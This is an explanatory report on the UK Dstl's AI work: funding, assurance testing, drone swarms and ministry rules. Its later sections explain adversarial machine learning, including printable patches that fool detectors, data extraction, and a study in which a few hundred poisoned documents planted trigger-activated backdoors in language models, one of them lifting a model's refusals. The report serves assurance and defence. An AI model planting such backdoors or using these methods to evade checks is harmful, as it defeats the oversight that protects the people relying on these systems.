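# The UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and its work on artificial intelligence

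## What is Dstl, and how does it organise its AI research?

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the science and technology agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. Its staff work in more than 20 fields, including chemical and biological defence, explosives forensics, laser weapons, cyber security and artificial intelligence (AI). They advise ministers and commanders, run experiments and trials, and commission research from companies and universities. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Dstl scientists identified the poison as Novichok within days. Dstl's AI work is harder for outsiders to follow because much of it is classified and contractors do a large part of the rest.

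### Why the government keeps its own laboratory

The government created Dstl on 1 July 2001, when it broke up the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA). Most of DERA's activities, the ones industry could take over, went to Qinetiq, a company the government later floated on the stock exchange. Dstl kept the rest. In 2018 it took in the Home Office's Centre for Applied Science and Technology, which expanded its work on policing and domestic security.

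Dstl's two main sites are Porton Down in Wiltshire, which is the headquarters, and Portsdown West in Hampshire. It had six sites in 2018 and has since left several, including Fort Halstead. Dstl employs around 4,800 people, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, according to *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, a Dstl article for its 25th anniversary in mid-2026. The headcount at the end of March 2025 was 5,063.

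Dstl (2025), in its annual report for 2024/25, said that some of this science is kept in government rather than bought from companies because it is sensitive or depends on collaboration with international partners. The agency added that it mostly operates where there are few private suppliers or no real market. The defence minister Maria Eagle (2025), in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, gave similar reasons, saying that officials must lead some early-stage research, that the market cannot sustain fields such as chemical and biological defence, and that the ministry has to remain an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to judge what suppliers offer.

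This reasoning fits chemical defence very well but AI less well, because private firms lead the field in AI and are eager to sell. The argument for employing AI scientists in government therefore has to rest on secrecy, work with allies and the government's role as an intelligent customer, and hardly at all on a missing market.

### Who pays, and who does the work

Dstl covers its running costs by charging its customers. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl): Framework Document, March 2025* (2025), the ministry owns Dstl and is its main customer. The ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser leads the commissioning of research, with help from a head-office directorate called Defence Science and Technology (DST), and holds Dstl to account for delivering it. DST officials own the main programmes on which Dstl's AI scientists work, so the scientists do not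 set their agenda alone.

The agency then divides the work between its own staff and outside partners. The balance shifted sharply in 2024/25, the latest year with Dstl figures in the table.

| £ million | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total operating income | 1,102 | 971 |
| Income from the ministry's core science and technology programme | 597 | 481 |
| Research through outside partners | 461 | 336 |
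| Staff costs | 365 | 374 |

Spending on research through partners fell by £125 million, or 27 per cent, while staff costs rose slightly. Dstl attributed the fall to pressure on the core programme as the ministry tried to balance its budget. When the ministry's budget is tight, university groups and small firms that depend on Dstl contracts are affected before the scientists at Porton Down.

The contracts are numerous and, on average, modest. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025 two pager* (2025) puts Dstl's spending with UK-based companies at £413 million in one year, across 1,128 "technology solutions". That comes to about £366,000 each. (The sum does not line up with the £336 million in the table, which counts only subcontracted research and includes universities.)

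### What Dstl means by AI

*AI and data science*, Dstl's public overview, describes the field broadly as techniques for automatically performing tasks and discovering insights from data. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a system gets its behaviour from training data. A procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the rules by hand.

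Dstl calls a system autonomous when its AI components let it decide its own course of action. A drone that works out its own way around a threat would qualify, unlike one that flies a route fixed in advance.

### The AI Lab

Gavin Williamson, then Defence Secretary, announced the AI Lab on 21 May 2018, while hosting the first joint meeting of the British and American defence innovation boards. The Ministry of Defence's news story the next day, *Flagship AI Lab announced as Defence Secretary hosts first meet*, described the Lab as a single flagship for AI, machine learning and data science in defence, based at Porton Down. The Lab would study autonomous vehicles and "intelligent systems", countering fake news, using information to deter and de-escalate conflicts, defending computer networks, and decision aids for commanders.

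In the same announcement, the ministry said Dstl was already delivering "more than £20 million" of AI-related research and forecast significant growth. People usually associate this figure with the Lab, but it was not the Lab's budget. Dstl's total income in 2016/17 was £587 million, so AI then accounted for roughly 3 or 4 per cent of the agency's business.

The ministry announced no separate budget for the Lab, no director and no new building. The Lab has since developed into something much more like a network than a conventional laboratory. Dstl describes a flagship AI science and technology programme that delivers core research specific to defence. The programme also works across the agency's other fields, building communities of practice so that specialists can share what they know. The people involved, including staff and industrial and academic partners, cover nine areas. These include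 algorithms, data engineering, cloud computing, the weaknesses of AI, how people and machines work together, and testing. The testing contributes to assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system deserves trust.

This arrangement makes practical sense because military AI is usually part of something else, such as a ship's sensors, a planning tool or a chemical detector. For example, in a 2021 NATO exercise, Dstl and its industry partners put AI applications into the command spaces of a destroyer and a frigate to help crews spot a supersonic missile earlier and choose a response. The applications took almost ten years of research with suppliers, and they needed people who understood naval air defence as much as people who understood machine learning.

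In 2022 Dstl opened an AI and data science unit at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle, partly to make it easier for local people and institutions to work with the agency. Dstl also supplies part of the core team of the Defence AI Centre, a joint body that works to speed up AI adoption across the Ministry of Defence.

Dstl matches suppliers to research requirements through R-Cloud, an online marketplace, and does much of its AI contracting through two procurement frameworks, Serapis and Astrid. It also works with Google Cloud and Microsoft, funds the development of cyber-defence agents under its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, and takes part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private partnership that dates from 2024.

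### The universities and the Alan Turing Institute

Dstl's most visible academic venture was a joint centre with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) announced it in July of that year. The centre was first called the Defence Centre for AI Research (DARC), but by the launch it had been renamed the AI Research Centre for Defence (ARC-D). It was funded through the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser.

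ARC-D focused on problems that underlie military uses of AI. One was how to train a model without vast amounts of data, which is difficult in defence because examples of the event that matters, such as an incoming missile, may be very rare. Others were the use of AI in war games, the limits of AI models, managing multiple sensors, human-centred AI and ethics. The Turing was to run the centre from London and involve universities around the country. At launch, Dstl expected the centre to create at least five to eight academic posts from September 2022.

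A month before ARC-D was launched, a consortium led by the University of Exeter launched a related centre, the Defence Data Research Centre, which deals with the problems of using data for AI in defence.

Dstl and the Turing were still working together in 2026. The clearest example came through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds much of British university research in those subjects, so it does not show whether ARC-D itself still operates. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* lists the schemes in which both Dstl and EPSRC have invested: centres for doctoral training, further doctoral awards, research hubs for AI and quantum technology, and a programme called Future Compute. Dstl's stated aim is as much to secure a supply of highly qualified recruits in the fields where it needs them as to obtain research results.

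The partnership also funds projects, including two that came out of a "sandpit", a week-long event at which EPSRC brought together 60 academics, government scientists and national security staff to develop research ideas on AI for decision-making. Richard Walters of the Turing leads one of the two, AiTASHA, a two-year, £1.25 million programme with partners at Warwick, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Cardiff universities.

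The AiTASHA project plans to build a system for intelligence analysts, who have more data than anyone can read and limited means of gathering more. The system would recommend which existing data to look at first and which new data would be most useful to collect next. The analyst would still make the assessment and need to be able to defend it, so the team intends the recommendations to be explainable. Walters speaks warmly of the sandpit and the direct access it gave to the people with the problem, but does so as someone who won a grant there. The project has yet to demonstrate its intended benefits.

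### Reorganisation since 2025

In April 2025, Dstl joined the National Armaments Director (NAD) Group, which brings together the organisations that develop, buy and support military equipment. The Group is one of the four areas of the ministry described in the Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). A year after Dstl joined, the ministry's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires* declared the Group complete, with a single investment budget in place of eight procurement budgets.

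The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation, and Eagle told Parliament that month that it would evolve out of Dstl and DST. DST commissions the research and Dstl delivers it, and a 2015 review had recommended keeping those two functions independent of each other. Putting the customer and the supplier in the same organisation might save time and paperwork, but it would also remove a check on whether the laboratory's work is worth the money.

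The plan had become vaguer by September 2025, when the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) said in *Defence*, another written answer, that ministers had not yet decided on a model for the new organisation. He said that Dstl's status as an arm's-length body was under review and that the ministry might keep the Dstl name, which he called widely respected. Dstl has kept its name and, at least until July 2026, its legal form. The Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026), from that month, still lists it as an executive agency.

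The Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group*, an outline of the new structure, lists Dstl within a larger area called National Armaments Innovation, alongside UK Defence Innovation. Ministers told the UK Parliament that UK Defence Innovation, a new body, has a protected budget of £400 million a year. It has absorbed the Defence and Security Accelerator, which Dstl used to host and which funds outside inventors.

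On 28 October 2026 the ministry named Anthony Reeves to lead this area as its first Director General Innovation. Reeves came from the consultancy Deloitte, had worked at Microsoft, and once served as an infantry officer. EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* reported that the area also includes teams from the Defence Investment Unit and the Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre, and that the ministry estimates it has about 4,800 experts and scientists in total.

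That number is puzzling because Dstl gave the same one for itself alone a few months earlier. Both can be full headcounts only if the other three bodies are tiny or Dstl has shrunk. Perhaps the ministry reused Dstl's figure, or counted specialists but not support staff. Either way, 4,800 is a safer figure for Dstl in mid-2026 than for the whole area.

EconoTimes reported a budget of £3.7 billion for science, technology and innovation over four years. Reeves will oversee £1.6 billion of it, which matches four years of UK Defence Innovation's budget, and will "support" the other £2.1 billion, for core science and technology. The £2.1 billion matters more to Dstl, because the core programme is its largest single source of income. That sum averages £525 million a year. If "core" means the same thing in both sets of figures, this is more than the £481 million in 2024/25 but less than the £597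 million in 2023/24, even before allowing for inflation.

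## How does Dstl try to show that an AI system can be trusted?

Before a commander relies on an AI system, someone has to judge how it will behave and how much confidence that judgement deserves. Dstl describes its method for doing this in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), one of its "biscuit books", short guides to dip into over tea. The book is an introduction for non-specialists, with no formulas and no complete worked case, and it states plainly what nobody yet knows how to do.

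### Building the case

Dstl asks developers to set out the evidence for and against a system in a structured argument called an assurance case. The case helps a decision maker see how much confidence the evidence supports, but it does not guarantee anything. Developers should also try hard to make the system misbehave, and Dstl thinks a team with no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough.

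Some of the evidence is about how people built the system. This process-based evidence includes their engineering methods, records showing that they followed them and, to a limited extent, the supplier's track record. Product-based evidence comes from the system itself, often through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A test checks one function against a pass mark, while an evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. For example, a drone could meet its specification but fail validation because the user needs it to withstand jamming and the specification doesn't cover that.

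How much evidence a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail, how bad a failure would be, how many copies will run, and for how long. Dstl gives a transatlantic airliner as an example of a system that needs a great deal of evidence. A handful of machines that operate briefly, or that can do little harm, may need much less.

### Why learned behaviour is hard to trace

The guide follows a chain of requirements, computing hardware, data, algorithm, integration, the whole system and finally the "system-of-systems", meaning the other machines and people the system works with. Attackers can interfere at any point in the chain, and legal and ethical duties apply throughout.

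In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement all the way down this chain. For example, if a supply robot must stop for people, the engineers turn that rule into requirements for the sensors and brakes, and then into particular lines of code, each with its own test. When a test fails, they can look for the faulty line.

Machine learning breaks the trace because nobody writes the line of code that recognises a person. The requirement is defined only imprecisely, by thousands of training pictures labelled "person". If hardly any of them show someone lying down, the robot's developers have left casualties out of the requirement without deciding to. A failed test may reveal the gap, but the engineers can't tell from it what to change. They can add pictures and retrain, but then they have a different model to test.

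The loss function, the formula that scores mistakes during training, also contains part of the requirement, and choosing it is a safety decision. Dstl gives the example of a system that reads road signs. Mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign is much worse than most errors, so the formula should not penalise all errors equally.

The requirements for autonomous systems also tend to be vague from the start, because people want to use these systems in situations they cannot fully describe in advance. Dstl suggests concentrating on the requirements that matter for safety and phrasing them as things the system should always or never do.

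Developers often train a model on large computers and then run it on small ones that store numbers less precisely, so Dstl recommends testing on the operational hardware where possible. The results give confidence only in that combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and any change means testing again. The data also needs checking, for instance by having several people label the same images and comparing their answers. Two autonomous systems that work well alone can interfere with each other, and Dstl admits that there is no good way yet to decide which one to change.

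Most of the guide's seven references are earlier biscuit books or works on ethics. The technical one is *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a 39-page survey that Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2021. It covers the properties that developers should aim for, the methods available and the problems that remain. As "lifecycle" in its title suggests, the survey shares the guide's view that assurance has to continue throughout development and use rather than be left to a final test.

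### How many tests are enough?

Dstl sorts the inputs an algorithm might receive into four domains, so testers can concentrate on the ones that matter. The illustrative examples in this table are for the supply robot's person-detector.

| Domain | What it contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything the software can accept, including nonsense | An image of random dots |
| Operational | Inputs to expect in real use | People on a muddy track at dusk |
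| Failure | Inputs that may arrive when another part breaks | Pictures from a cracked camera |
| Adversarial | Inputs that may arrive during a deliberate attack | A person wearing a pattern designed to fool the detector |

The failure and adversarial domains are parts of the operational domain, which is a small part of the input domain, meaning everything the software accepts. A million test images spread evenly across the input domain could show almost nothing about how the software performs at dusk. Dstl therefore wants coverage that makes sense in context, such as similar numbers of images from each kind of weather, as well as mathematical coverage.

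Even with good coverage, testers must decide how many tests to run. Suppose the person-detector passes 3,000 tests without an error, and that the tests are independent and representative of real use. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 3,000 is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. So 0.1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, because at any higher rate the detector would pass every test less than one time in twenty.

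The true rate may be far lower than that. But if a fleet of these robots makes 100,000 detections a day, the evidence is still consistent with 100 errors a day. The team would need 300,000 tests without a mistake to bring the bound down to one error a day.

The assumptions are also generous. Three thousand frames from ten videos are closer to ten independent tests than to 3,000. The images may come from a dry training area when the robots will be used in snow. An enemy who finds one input that defeats the detector will use it repeatedly, so the average error rate will no longer mean much. The single figure also combines missing a person with stopping for a bush, although missing a person is much worse.

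### Letting something simpler take the strain

If developers cannot convincingly show that the AI itself is safe, Dstl says they may have to build safety into the rest of the system with conventional technology. For example, they could add a simple monitor that checks the AI's output and, if it looks wrong, replaces it with a default that brings the machine to a safe stop.

For the supply robot, a monitor could be a laser rangefinder and a short piece of ordinary code that stops the wheels when anything comes within two metres. The code does not need to recognise people, so engineers can trace and test it in the usual way. If the detector and the rangefinder each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person about once in a million encounters. At 100,000 encounters a day, that is one joint failure every ten days, compared with 100 failures a day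 for the detector alone. This calculation would not hold in fog, which can blind both sensors at once.

The developers still need some confidence in the AI, because a robot that keeps stopping for bushes is useless. Stopping can also be unsafe, and Dstl gives the example of a vehicle on a level crossing.

Monitors also suit some jobs much better than others. A conventional program can keep a drone inside an agreed area, but it has no simple rule for checking whether a truck belongs to the enemy or to a farmer. The technique therefore helps least with identifying targets, where mistakes can have the worst consequences.

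### Drones and the 2026 swarm trial

Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes ANVIL, a computer vision system the agency built to help drones find and identify targets. Soldiers lead the development of its models, and the equipment can adapt to new targets or conditions within 24 hours. Three Army units are receiving it. Dstl also led a trial of drones that detect landmines, and its *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* again emphasises how quickly people can retrain the models.

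Fast retraining is valuable when an enemy keeps changing its equipment, but it makes it harder to follow Dstl's own advice to test again after every change. A team would struggle to find 3,000 fresh, independent pictures of a new target in 24 hours because the target is new. Dstl's account of ANVIL gives no error rates and does not describe how a unit checks a model it has just retrained.

A good test bed would make repeated testing easier, and Dstl has been funding several kinds. In one three-day live demonstration, contractors linked existing models and simulations to show how a future test bed could evaluate uncrewed systems in bad weather, difficult terrain and different satellite navigation conditions. Live trials could then check the results.

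In February 2026 Dstl awarded the first phase of its Software Defined Swarms programme to a consortium led by Applied Intuition UK, which announced that it would deliver a complete test bed for swarms of low-flying drones. Janes reported that the consortium flew an eight-vehicle test on 28 April. The Armed Forces Minister, Al Carns, later told Parliament that the first phase of an Army and Dstl swarm project had finished that month and that its test bed was already in use, according to Forces News' *Army completes first phase of land drone swarm project* (2026). This is presumably the same project. A test bed can produce evidence, but its existence does not show that any particular swarm can be trusted.

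The best public view of swarms in the field comes from the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, which British, American and Australian troops carried out over three weeks near Copehill Down on Salisbury Plain. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes it as an Army experiment and quotes a Dstl lead scientist who worked on it, but does not say that Dstl ran it. The troops prepared for two weeks, and in the third the three nations took turns flying missions to test how well their systems shared data.

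The main achievement was a common way for the swarms to exchange information. Intelligence from a British swarm goes to a British server, which passes it to the American and Australian servers at once. The teams also worked on human control, with the three countries agreeing before a swarm takes any action what it may do. They shared training data too, and soldiers contributed large numbers of battlefield images so that the models could learn to tell friendly forces from enemy ones. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the swarms "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands".

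All three strands match parts of the 2021 guide. The swarm's rules are "always" and "never" requirements, the images need checks on their labels and origin, and the data exchange creates a system-of-systems. A drawback of instant sharing is that a wrong label on a truck would reach the allies as quickly as a correct one.

The Army calls the data sharing a significant breakthrough, but does not say how many missions the swarms flew, how often they identified objects correctly or whether anyone prepared an assurance case. Its account therefore supports the claim that the swarms were connected, but does not establish whether their identifications should be trusted. The 2027 experiment is due to combine real and virtual drones to match the numbers that might fly in combat. This should allow many more tests, provided the organisers can show that the virtual drones behave like real ones.

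### The ministry's rules, and who can apply them

Dstl's guide is advice, while the binding rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable AI in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published Part 1 in 2024 and calls it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, outlines the publication and lists ethics governance, quality, safety, security and assurance among its subjects. JSP 936 requires assurance, and a method like Dstl's is one way to meet that requirement.

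In response to JSP 936, each of the ministry's component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, a senior leader who must ensure that the organisation follows the policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes these officers as building AI governance into existing structures. This makes named people responsible, but they still need staff who can do the testing.

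Such staff are scarce. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on published documents and 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety and performance in general, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". Defence was short of technical expertise, secure computing and data infrastructure. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as standing still and thinking while others ran towards delivery.

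The interviewees found JSP 936 useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions but wanted more detail from it. Dstl had run into the same difficulty in 2021, when it said that how much assurance is enough for a given risk was still an unanswered question. Without an agreed standard, it is hard for companies that sell assurance to prove that their work is good and for officials to decide which of them to hire.

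Several interviewees nevertheless regarded outside firms as "critical", because defence cannot do all the work itself. One hoped that the government would set the thresholds, contractors would gather the evidence, and the government would then validate the result, either itself or through a third party. That would address the complaint that developers assess their own systems. It would also require officials who know enough to set sensible thresholds. The ministry gives this "intelligent customer" role as a reason for keeping Dstl.

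Secrecy makes assurance harder. Karner and colleagues found that assurance firms often cannot see the training data or learn how the forces will use a system, and that the need for security clearances limits the choice of firms. Their fifteen interviews are too few to measure how common these problems are. The companies interviewed also had a commercial interest in the subject, although officials made many of the same complaints about government.

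### Can outsiders check?

Campaigners want people outside defence to be able to check whether military AI can be trusted, too. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise doubts about human control. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, November 2026) extended the argument to civilian casualties and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure matters for assurance because Dstl's method includes evidence from real use, and the ministry cannot learn from harm it does not record.

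The campaign group Drone Wars UK has focused on speed. In *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, it argued that the Army's ASGARD targeting system erodes human oversight by rushing people into decisions, and that success against tanks on an open plain is little evidence of how it would perform in a city. In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, it reported that a £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". That phrase is too vague to show whether the exemptions extend to the safety rules in JSP 936.

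Drawing on a freedom-of-information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates for them. This finding concerns paperwork, so it is poor evidence about how the ministry tests weapons.

The government says it promotes "safe, legal and ethical" military AI. The Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran repeated this position on 20 October 2026 in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), and pointed to British work at the United Nations and with NATO. The answer came before both of Overton's articles and does not cover what outsiders can inspect.

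*Laying the Groundwork* gives the ministry's fuller defence, which rests on the senior officers and on an ethics panel with members from academia, industry and civil society. The panel had met ten times and had reviewed draft policy and real cases. Drone Wars UK has since reported that the ministry replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. If the new group has fewer independent members or a narrower remit, the ministry can no longer rely on part of this defence.

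Almost all of this criticism is aimed at the ministry or the Army. Dstl does not make ASGARD's targeting decisions, choose the ministry's ethics advisers or record civilian casualties. But the complaint about secrecy and contractors does apply to Dstl's work. When Janes reported on the Software Defined Swarms contract, ministry restrictions prevented it from getting further details.

Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the conditions in which a detector fails could use them to hide. Publishing the number of tests and the name of whoever independently checked them would reveal much less.

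## How does Dstl study attacks on AI, and what is its part in LASR?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. Dstl's 2021 assurance guide describes three such attacks: altering an input so that a working model gets it wrong, tampering with training data to plant a hidden fault, and recovering training data from a model in use. Possible attackers include hostile states, terrorists, criminals seeking money, and hobbyists who do harm by accident.

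### Altered inputs

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a model give the wrong answer. The attacker must control something in front of the camera, such as the paint on a vehicle, but does not need to alter the model. Having a copy of the model to practise on makes the attack easier.

A simplified detector shows why ordinary testing can miss the problem. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds the results and reports a person if the total is high enough. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by one step mostly cancels out, so it typically shifts the total by about 1 (0.01 × √10,000). If an attacker chooses each one-step change to push the total the same way, the shift is 100, and the image still looks clean to a person. Testers could add random noise to thousands of pictures without producing a shift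 that large. Real networks are more complicated, but they can also withstand random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

Dstl therefore recommends making red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system, an integral part of testing, and monitoring the system once it is in use. It also tells developers to check backup systems for shared weaknesses, because two detectors trained on the same pictures may both fail on the same pattern.

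Dstl's clearest public work on altered inputs is with Advai, a small British company. According to *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, an April 2025 case study from the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), DASA began funding Advai's research on attacks and defences in 2020. Advai then worked with Dstl on physical patches, which are printable patterns that disrupt image recognition. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, says a drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle entirely.

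By April 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase directly with Dstl. Sully says the company can now make its patterns resemble existing ones so that they don't stand out. It can design them with full access to the target model ("white box") or without it ("black box"). Black-box design matters more in war because an enemy will not give access to its model.

DASA presents this work as a way to find weaknesses in AI, but a texture that hides a van from a drone is also camouflage. The claims come from the company's chief executive. DASA, which paid for some of the work, gives no success rates, ranges or weather conditions, so it is unclear whether a pattern that works in a demonstration would also work on a muddy vehicle at 500 metres.

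Dstl also helps to fund and write academic research on robustness, meaning how much an input can change before a model's answer does. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2021) received funding from a Dstl project on the safety of underwater vehicles that use machine learning, and from European and British research funders. Its method combines robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

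For example, suppose 90 per cent of a detector's images come in daylight, with an error rate of 0.01 per cent, and 10 per cent come at dusk, with an error rate of 1 per cent. The overall error rate is about 0.11 per cent, nearly all of it from dusk images, so that is where more tests would help. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also takes account of which inputs are likely. Its co-authors include Alec Banks and Victoria Cox, who work for Dstl.

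Weighting by likelihood suits accidents better than attacks, since an enemy who knew about the weakness would always come at dusk.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden fault that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. To plant one, an attacker must add or change training data, or tamper with the model before the customer receives it. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A person-detector could pass 3,000 independent tests and still ignore anyone who wears a certain badge, if no test picture contains the badge.

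Dstl wrote in 2021 that an attacker needs to change only a small amount of data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how small that amount is for language models. The team came from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, ETH Zurich, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models.

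The researchers trained 72 language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. They compared the models' output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant the output had visibly broken down.

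With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 600 times as much text. A bigger training set therefore does not dilute the poison as researchers had expected, and it gives attackers more places to put it.

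Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The finding is relevant to systems such as ANVIL, Dstl's target-finding software for drones, whose users can retrain its models within a day. A few hundred poisoned images could matter even in a large collection, and users who retrain a model that quickly have little time to look for them.

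That comparison is limited because ANVIL works on images, and soldiers' pictures are harder for an enemy to reach than the public web. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler fault than overlooking one type of tank. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the main training stage survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. In one of their experiments, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

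Dstl advises developers to take training data only from trustworthy sources, control every change to it, and search trained models for backdoors. The search is the hardest of these steps. In the summer of 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a call for research proposals in AI security, still listed as open questions whether anyone can detect interference from a model's behaviour alone, whether changes in a model's files can distinguish a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning, and how far a buyer can check that a supplier used the training data it claims. Until someone answers these questions, trusted data is the better defence, but it is little help to someone who buys a ready-made model and never sees the data.

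### Recovering the training data

Training leaves traces of the data in a model's parameters, and an attacker can sometimes use them to recover some of that data. The attacker needs either the parameters, perhaps from a captured drone, or the chance to run the model repeatedly. Dstl warns that "a surprisingly small number" of runs can reveal a worrying amount. For a military model, the recovered pictures might show which enemy vehicles the ministry has photographed and how clearly.

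Accuracy tests cannot catch this because they check only whether the answers are right, not what else they disclose. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute noted that attacks that reconstruct training data worked only on simpler kinds of model, but that progress was rapid. It asked researchers how much protection differential privacy can provide before the model becomes too inaccurate or too slow. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect a model.

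Dstl tells developers to consider the risk and protect sensitive data, but its guide gives no specific remedy. Red teaming is the most suitable of the guide's general measures, because a friendly team can try to extract the data before an enemy does. Monitoring can reveal a suspicious series of queries to a model on a ministry server, but it doesn't help once the enemy has captured the drone carrying the model.

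### Red teaming and the TORVICE trial

A red team also has to attack the compressed version of a model that will be used in the field. The Alan Turing Institute reported mixed evidence on whether compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely makes it easier or harder to attack.

Dstl has taken part in a trial of attacks on whole vehicles through AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the UK and the US. The Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE) trial ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, Savage (2024) reported for Janes. Unarmed British and American robotic vehicles stood in for autonomous launchers and other vehicles on long-range strike missions, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference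 with their positioning and timing signals.

Guy Powell of Dstl was the trial's technical authority. Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* reports "a large number of missions", including route reconnaissance, and says the outcomes will make the systems more resilient. Neither it nor U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) says how many missions the vehicles completed, which attacks stopped them or what the engineers changed.

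The attacks also targeted sensors and signals, not what a model had learned. Jamming satellite navigation would disrupt a conventional vehicle too. TORVICE is good evidence that Dstl tests machines against an active opponent, but weak evidence that it studies adversarial machine learning.

### The launch of LASR

Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference in London on 25 November 2024 (*Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*). He said the laboratory was "at the University of Oxford". LASR (2024) left out that phrase when it quoted the speech in its launch notice. The omission was justified because LASR is a partnership of several institutions.

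The government provided an initial £8.22 million from its Integrated Security Fund. That is about 2 per cent of what Dstl spent on research through outside partners in 2024/25. ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024), a trade body's copy of the announcement, calls the model "catalytic", meaning that public money should attract investment from industry.

*Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) and Plexal's *LASR work commences* describe who would do what in LASR. Plexal is an innovation company based in east London.

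| Partner | Announced role |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Research on weaknesses in models, signs of interference and safeguards against misuse |
| University of Oxford | Ten doctoral students across five departments, and studies of AI supply chains and national preparedness |
| Queen's University Belfast | A hub where companies and academics can develop AI-based security technology |
| Plexal | Work with companies, and bringing research to market |
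| Government | Initial funding, and work with companies on tools for both civil and military use |

Some of LASR's work was not new. The Turing's share closely matches topics in its call for proposals, which closed in September 2024, almost three months before LASR's launch. The Turing offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project and described the call as part of a multi-year programme with government agencies. LASR may have given a name and extra money to work already under way.

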